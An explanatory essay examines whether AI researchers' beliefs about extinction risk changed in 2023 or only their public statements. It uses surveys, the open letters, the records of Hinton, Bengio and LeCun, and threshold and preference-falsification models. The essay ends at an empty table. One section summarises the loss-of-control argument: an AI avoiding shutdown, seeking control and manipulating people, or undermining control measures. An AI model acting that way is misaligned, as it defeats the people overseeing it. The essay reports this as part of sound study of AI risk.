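# Did experts' beliefs about AI risk change in 2023, or only what they said in public?

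## The 2023 statements and the question they raise

In the spring of 2023, several hundred artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and executives signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. They included two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, also signed. To people following the news, the experts seemed to have changed their minds.

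Anonymous surveys of the same profession give a different picture. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to people who have published at leading AI conferences. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a median answer of 5% for that outcome in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 5% again in both 2022 and 2023. The 2022 round closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 round opened about four months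 after the last of that spring's big statements, so the median was the same before and after the whole wave of warnings.

These two records don't strictly contradict each other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can sincerely sign a warning about it, and most people would find that chance alarming. The signatories were also self-selected, and there were few of them compared with the 2,778 researchers who took part in the October 2023 survey. The main puzzle is why so many prominent people spoke up in 2023 rather than earlier, if the typical researcher already gave such outcomes a 5% chance in 2016.

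Belief here means how likely a researcher privately thinks a catastrophe is and how soon they think it could come. Public expression means what they say or sign under their own name. An open letter records only public expression. An anonymous survey is better evidence of belief, though it has its own problems.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program that learns to read and write ordinary language from vast amounts of text. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots within months.

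The first of the big public statements was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

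Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* on 29 March that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three Turing Award winners, signed that day, according to an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later 31,810, but few of the signatories came from the leading labs.

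A signature on the March letter is weak evidence of what the signer thought about extinction. The letter raises propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization, and its main text does not use the word "extinction". It also demands a policy that a very worried person could still think unwise. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the Turing Award winners, was very worried but did not sign. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), that if everyone in the United States stopped developing AI, China would get a big lead.

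Hinton gave that interview because he had just left Google. His departure made headlines around the world because ChatGPT and its rivals are built on his research on neural networks. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He told the BBC that he had also left because he was 75 and it was time to retire.

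The last and shortest of the statements was the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence of 22 words published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories state that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the *New York Times*. Hinton and Bengio were among them, along with the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists many more:

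- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI;
- Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, scientists behind OpenAI's GPT models and the Go-playing program AlphaGo;
- professors from Chinese universities;
- specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology.

The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Yann LeCun, the third of the Turing Award winners and then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had Meta's other leaders. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft had not signed either, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), although Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer had.

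Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about the exact danger, or about what to do, could all sign it. This worked for Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, who signed it after not signing the March letter. The center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it. The center explains in a preamble that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" that many experts shared this concern. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

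The one-sentence May statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both have signed it without misgivings. Signing it is better evidence than signing the March letter that a person took extinction seriously, but it does not show how likely they thought extinction was.

Public warnings have continued since. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The call has drawn 134,015 signatures. Some researchers now also publicly estimate the risk. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

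### What the signatories fear

In 2023 the fear was mostly about AI systems that did not exist yet. Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, but that they soon might be.

Engineers train a modern AI system until it performs well rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they have no sure way to check that it ends up with the goals they intended. Having more control helps with almost any goal, and so does not being switched off. A system that became better than any human at planning, programming and persuasion, and that could choose its own intermediate steps toward a goal, might therefore take control away from people without malice and without anyone having programmed it to. Hinton made a version of this argument at a conference in May 2023, adding that a machine would not need to pull levers if it could manipulate people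 into pulling them (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, 2023). If people lost control permanently, their survival would depend on whether the system's goals happened to allow for it.

This is usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both cases where AI systems actively undermine control measures and cases where people passively cede control, for example by letting AI systems gradually build up economic and governmental influence.

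People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Weeks after the May statement, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into four categories, only one of which is AI systems that escape control ("rogue AIs"). The others are malicious use, such as a group designing a deadly virus with AI's help; competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems; and failures inside the organizations that build them.

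Some of these paths leave people alive but permanently unable to decide their own future, and some of ESPAI's questions group that result with extinction. "Extinction-level outcome" here means either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

### Four ways to change one's view

A headline that an expert has changed their view on AI risk can mean at least four things.

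- The probability they give to catastrophe has changed. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, a higher figure than he had given before, according to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* (2024).
- They expect it at a different time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047, Grace and colleagues found.
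- They pay the subject more attention. In August 2023 Bengio wrote that he had not been "paying enough attention" to the possibility of losing control to superhuman AI, in an essay entitled *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.
- They have become willing to speak. Hendrycks called the May statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had until then expressed their concerns only in private, Roose reported.

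Probability and timing are both parts of belief, while willingness to speak affects only what people say in public. Attention is harder to classify. Someone may vaguely estimate the risk at 5% for years, do nothing about it, and then start to take it seriously. Their survey answer would stay the same, yet it would be odd to say that nothing in their mind had changed.

Any of the four can change without the others. For instance, ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes has no date, so a respondent can forecast HLMI ten years earlier than before and still answer 5%.

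Experts' beliefs and their public statements can also change together, which makes the two hard to separate. Hinton said in May 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views, a remark that Fortune (2023) and many other outlets repeated. The full sentence is about whether machines will become more intelligent than people, which he now thought was close, so the change was mainly in timing. He was also leaving Google at the time, which changed what he felt free to say. His remark gave no estimate of the chance of extinction, though a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that his estimate had jumped.

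### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for what happened in 2023, and they differ over which of these things moved.

One explanation is that researchers were already concerned and it became safe to say so, which would mean that their public statements changed a lot while their beliefs changed little. Another is that capable language models changed researchers' beliefs, and their statements changed as a result. A third is that the statements reflected publicity more than expert opinion, because a vocal minority, some of them with AI products to sell, got far more coverage than their share of the field would justify.

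The third had supporters from the start. On the day the May statement appeared, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused its backers of pointing at a monster to distract people from their companies' practices, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

The explanation may differ from person to person. Of the roughly 350 people who signed in May, some may have worried quietly for a decade, some may have been alarmed by GPT-4, and some may have seen an advantage in signing. The disagreement is over how many people were in each group, and whether the thousands of researchers who signed nothing had changed their views at all.

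## The view that concern already existed and became safe to voice

Dan Hendrycks called the May statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He told Roose that there was a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community," that the field had only "a handful of doomers" (slang for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe). He said many people would express concern privately.

Hendrycks's account doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind in 2023. On this account, many researchers had worried for years but kept quiet because they thought few colleagues agreed and that speaking might make them look foolish, and they spoke up once enough respected people had done so.

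The organizers of both letters hoped to make concern about AI safer to voice. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, six months after the March letter. Tegmark described "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" that people would not voice for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". He had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) says the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". The Center for AI Safety announced the May statement in a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, and said it hoped to move extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

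The Center for AI Safety's preamble to the statement only partly supports this account. The center wanted to make it common knowledge that a "growing number" of experts took the most severe risks seriously. If the number was growing, some of those experts had presumably changed their minds.

### Kuran's theory of hidden opinion

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) presents the economist Timur Kuran's theory of how a common opinion can stay hidden for years and then surface within weeks. Kuran wanted to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the shah's fall but told close associates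 that the shah would survive.

Kuran's explanation is that people were hiding what they thought. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. In choosing what to say in public, they try to maximize

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

where x is the private preference and y is the public one. R stands for reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments that other people hand out for taking position y. Supporting either side becomes more rewarding as more people openly support it. N stands for integrity. It is highest when y equals x and falls as the two move apart, because people dislike misrepresenting themselves. The formula leaves out any effect that the person might have on the outcome, since one voice almost never decides it.

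Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his 1995 book on the subject, which describes a private preference as what someone would express "in the absence of social pressures". That description applies to beliefs about AI as well as to preferences about governments.

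In one of Kuran's worked examples, nobody openly supports the opposition, and this is stable because nobody expects others to do so. But if people came to expect that more than 20% of them supported the opposition, those who most wanted change would declare their support. Their example would make it easier for slightly less committed people to follow, and the process would continue until everyone openly supported the opposition, without anyone's private preference changing.

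Three things can shift in this model: what people expect others to support, the rewards for supporting each side, and private opinion. Under the right conditions, a shift in either of the first two can set off a revolution. A shift in private opinion can make a revolution more likely but cannot start one alone. In another of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population comes to want the most complete change possible, but nobody speaks out.

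The theory would explain why AI researchers stayed quiet for so long and then suddenly spoke up. The letters showed researchers that more colleagues were worried than they had thought, and the famous names made it less embarrassing to agree. Kuran also gives more weight to influential people, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. By the same logic, Hinton's signature would count for more than a graduate student's. ChatGPT could also have made people more willing to speak without changing their beliefs, because talk of dangerous AI sounds less like science fiction to listeners who have used a chatbot.

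In Kuran's model, every citizen does better by backing one side than by staying neutral. AI researchers could stay neutral more easily. A researcher who thought AI had a one in twenty chance of ending in extinction could spend a decade publishing papers on image recognition without saying anything false. This kind of silence compromised their integrity very little, so it could last a long time even if the penalty for speaking was mild.

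Long silence may also affect what people think. According to a review of Kuran's book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, preference falsification pushes ideas out of private consciousness as well as public debate. People who never hear colleagues discuss extinction may never work out what they think about it. They would have had no settled belief to reveal in 2023, so the end of the silence would have changed what they believed as well as what they said.

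### When everyone misjudges everyone else

Sociologists call Hendrycks's "misconception" pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most members of a group misjudge what the others think. Each person stays silent and takes the others' silence as a sign of indifference.

An anecdote from 2017 shows how AI researchers could hide their interest in safety from one another. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is a blogger's account of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in California that January, where AI researchers, economists and others discussed the technology's risks. It describes a well-received talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

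This is a single secondhand story from six years before the 2023 letters, and it concerns a research interest, which is weaker than a belief that AI may kill everyone. Prominent researchers were already applauding calls to break the taboo in 2017, so the silence can't have been complete, and anyone who holds this view has to explain why the taboo lasted until 2023.

The blogger also wrote that the conference was very good at creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI's goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed." Public agreement could likewise have led researchers who underestimated their colleagues' concern before 2023 to overestimate it afterwards.

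Speakers may help keep a subject embarrassing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025) argues that listeners who sense a speaker's shame treat the concern as shameful, and that they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker does. The essay also argues that people, especially those working in AI policy, should still be saying what they believe more loudly and more often. This is an activist's impression, but it suggests that some people were still holding back after 2023.

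### Granovetter's threshold model

How many people speak can depend on very small differences between groups. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed this with an imaginary riot. A hundred people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

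If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, one person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F gives the share whose threshold is at or below any given level. In the first crowd, 1% act at the start, which makes 2% willing, then 3%, up to 100%. In the second, 1% act, and the share with a threshold of 1% or less is still only 1%, so the process stops.

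The same arithmetic applies if the 100 people are researchers deciding whether to say publicly that AI might cause extinction. All 100 speak in one case and only one speaks in the other, though their private views can be identical in both. A threshold describes what someone will do, and Granovetter is explicit that it does not reveal what they think is right. He expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Similarly, a researcher who waits for two colleagues to speak instead of one may be just as worried but have a less secure job. Thresholds can also fall without a change in belief. When Hinton left Google, he no longer had to consider how his warnings would affect his employer.

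This is a threshold cascade: each person speaks once enough others have, so speech can spread while private views stay fixed. (In an information cascade, by contrast, people adopt the view itself because others hold it.)

Granovetter's example of evenly spaced thresholds is unusually fragile, but more realistic groups can tip just as suddenly. He also took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. Around six people ended up rioting when the standard deviation was just under about 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just above that. Friendships also affect who joins. Someone with a threshold of 50% would stay out if 48 of the 100 people were rioting. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those are rioting, and friends count double, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

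Real people are less predictable than this model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who normally waits for two others to speak will occasionally speak after one, which can continue a chain that would otherwise have stopped. This suggests that the 2023 wave did not depend on one particular signature. Even with this randomness, the number of researchers who speak does not measure how many are worried.

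The silence before 2023 is therefore weak evidence that few researchers were concerned, and the letters are equally weak evidence that most were. Kuran gives an example in which the rewards for speaking shift dramatically toward the opposition, yet its open support rises only from zero to 5%, because too few people privately sympathize. A few hundred signatures from a field of many thousands could be a small cascade of this kind. Some people may also join without sharing the view. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys about stealing cars. Most did not think it was right or much want to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing.

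### What would count for and against this view

Hidden belief can too easily explain whatever researchers do, because those who voice concern can be said to have held it all along, and those who stay silent can be said to be still hiding it. The view is useful only if it rules out some findings. It makes at least five predictions.

- Before 2023, a substantial share of researchers should have reported concern when they could do so anonymously. If hardly any did, there was little to reveal.
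- Their anonymous answers should have changed little across 2023. A large jump would suggest that minds had changed.
- Statements under researchers' own names should have jumped, with each new group of speakers making it easier for the next. If most signatories would have signed whoever else did, there was no cascade.
- People who spoke up in 2023 should have been worried earlier. If most of them privately dismissed the risk until they saw GPT-4, the view is wrong about them.
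- Researchers should have underestimated how many colleagues were concerned. If their guesses were accurate or too high, pluralistic ignorance was not what kept them quiet.

Speaking must also have carried some real or expected cost before 2023, or there was nothing for it to become safe from.

The jump in named statements certainly happened, but it does little to favor this view because the two rival explanations also predict it. Independent reactions to a common cause can look very much like a cascade. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, responding to the rain and hardly at all to one another. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been a common cause of this kind. The May statement went to Hinton and a few other well-known experts before it reached the labs, which is some evidence of mutual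 influence, though anyone organizing a petition would start with well-known people.

The median answer of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 fits the first two predictions. It is consistent with concern having already existed and is evidence against a large general rise in researchers' estimates of the risk. It is also consistent with a vocal minority making all the public statements while other researchers' views stayed the same. The most useful evidence for distinguishing these two explanations is whether the people who spoke had worried earlier and whether their colleagues had misjudged one another's views.

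Kuran defines a private preference as the answer a person would give in a secret ballot, and an anonymous survey is about as close to that as anyone is likely to get. Some researchers may have hidden their concern even from anonymous surveys, but anyone who uses this possibility to defend the view against contrary survey results needs to propose another way to test it.

Researchers' own memories are poor evidence of what they believed before 2023. Kuran warns that after a revolution people exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old order, and after elections more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. The New Republic's review of his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quotes a Hungarian who said a year after Communism fell, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." A researcher who says in 2024 that they had been worried since 2015 may be remembering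 correctly, but the memory is also flattering. Kuran praises the historian Alexis de Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents written before the French Revolution. The equivalent here would be emails, talks and survey answers from before ChatGPT.

Even the view's supporters report some changes of mind. In the interview where he described pent-up anxiety, Tegmark also told Albergotti that he saw "a huge shift in timelines" among company leaders and leading researchers, from decades to one or two years. Expectations about timing are beliefs, so more changed than what experts said in public. It could still be true, more narrowly, that many researchers already thought a catastrophe likely enough to warn about, and in 2023 came to feel able to do so.

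## The view that capable language models changed researchers' minds

Several of the best-known people who spoke up in 2023 had discussed the same danger on the record years earlier, and some had dismissed it. In 2018 the futurist Martin Ford asked Yoshua Bengio about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that a superintelligent AI might threaten humanity. Bengio said he was not concerned and called such scenarios unrealistic and, as far as he could tell, science fiction. Five years later he signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

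If Bengio meant what he told Ford, he had no hidden worry to reveal in 2023. The second explanation is that he and others changed their minds because language models did things they had not expected to see for decades. If so, they should have been fairly calm beforehand, become more worried soon after encountering particular systems, and given reasons related to what those systems could do.

*Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) is a good source for experts' views before capable language models appeared. Between February and August 2018, Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI scientists and entrepreneurs, including all three of the Turing Award winners, and asked each about the risks. The interviewees could revise and expand the transcripts, so their answers were more considered than a remark to a reporter. But they were still speaking under their own names, and anyone who wanted to hide a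 fear could have hidden it from Ford too.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton told Ford that in 10 to 100 years a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. He saw only a very small chance of this before the end of the next decade, and he expected reasoning to be one of the later abilities to arrive. He also thought there was a high probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the century. He called nuclear war and a lab-made virus existential threats "much bigger than AI" and said people should worry about those rather than ultra-intelligent systems.

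By 2015, Geoffrey Hinton already knew the argument that a smarter machine might escape control. That year the *New Yorker* published Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the argument famous. In it, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected such AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control it, Hinton replied that babies can control their mothers because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

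Eight years later he used almost the same comparison, including the mother and baby, in an interview with The Spectator, *‘We may be history’* (2023). His argument about control had hardly changed, but his timeline had become much shorter. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he obviously no longer thought so. He told The Spectator that it was maybe 20 years away, maybe five.

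Two language models, PaLM and GPT-4, seem to have persuaded Hinton. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Hinton told The Spectator he was shocked that it could explain why a joke was funny. In a question-and-answer session that the blogger paserbyp (2023) reposted, he cited GPT-4's performance as one reason he had "completely" changed his mind over the previous few months about how computer models compare with the brain.

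Hinton's new view rests on how much more easily artificial neural networks can share knowledge than people can. Brains and artificial networks both store knowledge in the strengths of their connections. People cannot copy those strengths to each other, because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to teach each other slowly, through words and examples. But engineers can run thousands of identical copies of an artificial network, which can each learn from different material and share the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what any one of them learns. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them learned. He also gave the example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that most doctors never see.

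None of this was new in 2023. Engineers had always been able to copy a network, and Hinton had told Ford in 2018 that people cannot pass on their connection strengths. He had also predicted that advanced AI would take the form of communities of systems that learn from one another, though he expected them to do this much as people do. But he told The Spectator that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better. While he believed that, the ability to make thousands of copies of a network was not very frightening. It became alarming once PaLM and GPT-4 had led him to suspect that networks might be the better learners.

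The earlier date could by itself have raised his estimate of the danger. In 2018 he thought that a war or a virus might well wipe out humanity before AI could. If smarter-than-human AI is 5 to 20 years away instead of up to 100, there is less time for one of those disasters to happen first and for researchers to work out how to control the AI.

### What Hinton could say at Google

Hinton's departure from Google is some evidence that the first explanation, that existing concern became safe to voice, applies to him. Besides his age, he gave *The Spectator* two reasons for leaving. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, which would be more credible from outside, and he was aware of censoring himself, which he thought inevitable in any organization, even one that never tells its staff what to say. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies in public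 until he had quit.

This explains a delay of about a year at most, because he dated his change of view to 2022 in one interview and to the previous few months in another, and he left Google in the spring of 2023. It cannot explain the years before that. He was already working there in 2015, when he told a magazine reporter that smarter machines would be hard to control. His own explanation for the gap, given to The Spectator, is that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". In other words, he had an argument for the danger but paid it little attention while the danger seemed remote.

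### Hinton's numbers since 2023

Hinton's probabilities are less informative than his dates. When The Spectator pressed him for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, he first declined to give a number, then offered what he called a very sloppy version of Pascal, that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. That same year he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 10%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), and a year later he raised the figure. These changes don't show that he became much calmer during 2023 and then more worried in 2024.

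Some reported changes in Hinton's dates are not real changes either. In May 2023 he said "maybe 20 years, maybe five", which meant roughly 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he told CBS that superintelligence could arrive in 4 to 19 years, which meant 2029 to 2044. PPC Land, a trade news site, described this as a significant acceleration from his estimates of two years before. He did say that AI had developed even faster than he had thought, and he had a new worry, AI agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions.

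By September 2026 Hinton had shortened his timeline again. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he once thought the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Responding to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, he said about 10% seemed not unreasonable. In December 2024 he had said 10% to 20% within three decades. Spread evenly, that is between 3% and 7% per decade, so 10% within ten years is an increase if the figures are taken literally.

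Hinton does not want people to take his probability estimates literally. In the same interview he said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, although 1% would be silly. A month later he repeated the range of 10% to 20% to the *Guardian*, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it had no basis in science or research. 凤凰网 reported that Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He pointed out that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. His reasoning has stayed much the same. In September 2026 he was still making his argument about intermediate goals, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

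### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio's change is better documented because he wrote about it while it was happening.

Bengio had signed warnings before. One was a letter to a Korean university that seemed to be starting research on autonomous weapons. Another was the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference in California. Under one of the 23 principles, catastrophic or existential risks from AI need planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. Someone who thinks the expected impact is tiny can agree to that, and Bengio's interview with Ford the following year suggests that he did think so. He said it was fine for some people to study the question but feared that it distracted from killer robots, political manipulation and biased data. He allowed that things might be different in a few decades.

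In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on how people might lose control of AI. He recalled in his August 2023 essay that he had understood the arguments intellectually but had not digested what they meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course. He believed that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", that the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel threatening, and that safety measures were hard to design for machines that did not exist yet.

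When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed anyway. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and longer or better training rather than anything fundamentally new in its design. If networks could get that far without the missing ingredient, he no longer had much reason to think human-level AI was generations away. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

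Bengio at first worried more about people misusing AI than about extinction. His *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, posted in early April 2023, explains why he had signed the pause letter. He wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier and that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind. But most of the post is about misuse: disinformation, threats to democracy, and too much power in too few hands. He answered the question of whether fears of AI were science fiction by pointing to discrimination and to drones that can kill. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and wrote that the harms to people alive today were much more tangible.

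By the end of May he had signed the extinction statement. In August he wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that researchers, including himself until then, were racing to build such systems anyway. So within about four months, loss of control to AI went from a long-term risk he thought worth studying to one of his central concerns.

In the August essay, Bengio also explains why he had not reached this view sooner. Accepting that advanced AI might be catastrophic meant questioning the value of a career that began in 1986, and he thinks people naturally dismiss such thoughts or look for reassuring arguments. He had been "looking the other way". This differs from Kuran's preference falsification, because Bengio does not report believing one thing and saying another. His own wish to see his work as good kept him from forming the belief. His case is closer to Kuran's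 idea that long silence keeps people from thinking a matter through, although Bengio mostly avoided the question in his own thoughts.

He acknowledges that biases probably still affect his judgment, and some bias might well work in the other direction now that he is known for his warnings. He has not returned to his earlier view. *It keeps me awake at night*, a later interview in Nature, reports that he has shifted his focus toward the risks of advanced AI.

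### Yann LeCun and Douglas Hofstadter

LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio, but he did not become alarmed. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

He had given Ford his reasons in 2018. He said the desire to take over the world has to do with testosterone, not intelligence, so a clever machine would not want power unless someone gave it that desire. Engineers would train a machine's values much as parents teach children right from wrong. He expected progress to be gradual, because every physical process runs into friction and limits. He also thought that anyone who could build a dangerous general AI could probably build a specialized one to destroy it. He compared worrying about control to worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the engine, which would be harder to invent.

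Only the last of these depends much on how far away the technology is. Bengio, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee that recent progress had led all three prizewinners to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human levels. This is a secondhand account of LeCun's view, but if it is right, he also changed his mind about timing, and the change mattered less to him. Hinton and Bengio had set the danger aside largely because it was remote, and GPT-4 undermined that reason. LeCun could be equally impressed by GPT-4 and remain calm, because a chatbot that reasons well is not evidence that machines want power or that engineers will fail to train them properly.

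PaLM and GPT-4 showed that machines were more capable than expected, but not that a more capable machine would turn against people. Hinton and Bengio got that idea from older arguments, which Hinton had known since at least 2015 and Bengio since at least 2019. A researcher who found those arguments weak in 2018 had little reason to find them stronger in 2023.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is often cited as someone who changed his mind. In June 2022 he wrote in the *Economist* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, answered nonsensical questions with nonsense, and he described a hollowness beneath its flashy surface. A year later he called AI terrifying. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes him saying that he thought about it practically every day and that it depressed him more than anything had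 in a very long time.

Hofstadter was afraid of AI before GPT-4, though. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opened her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told a room of engineers that he was terrified. He feared then that a few simple tricks might reproduce human creativity and make it seem shallow. That is different from fearing extinction, and his words in Matuschak's note don't make clear which he meant in 2023.

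The table sets the four records side by side and shows whether probability, timing, attention or willingness to speak changed.

| Researcher | Before 2023 | From 2023 on | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
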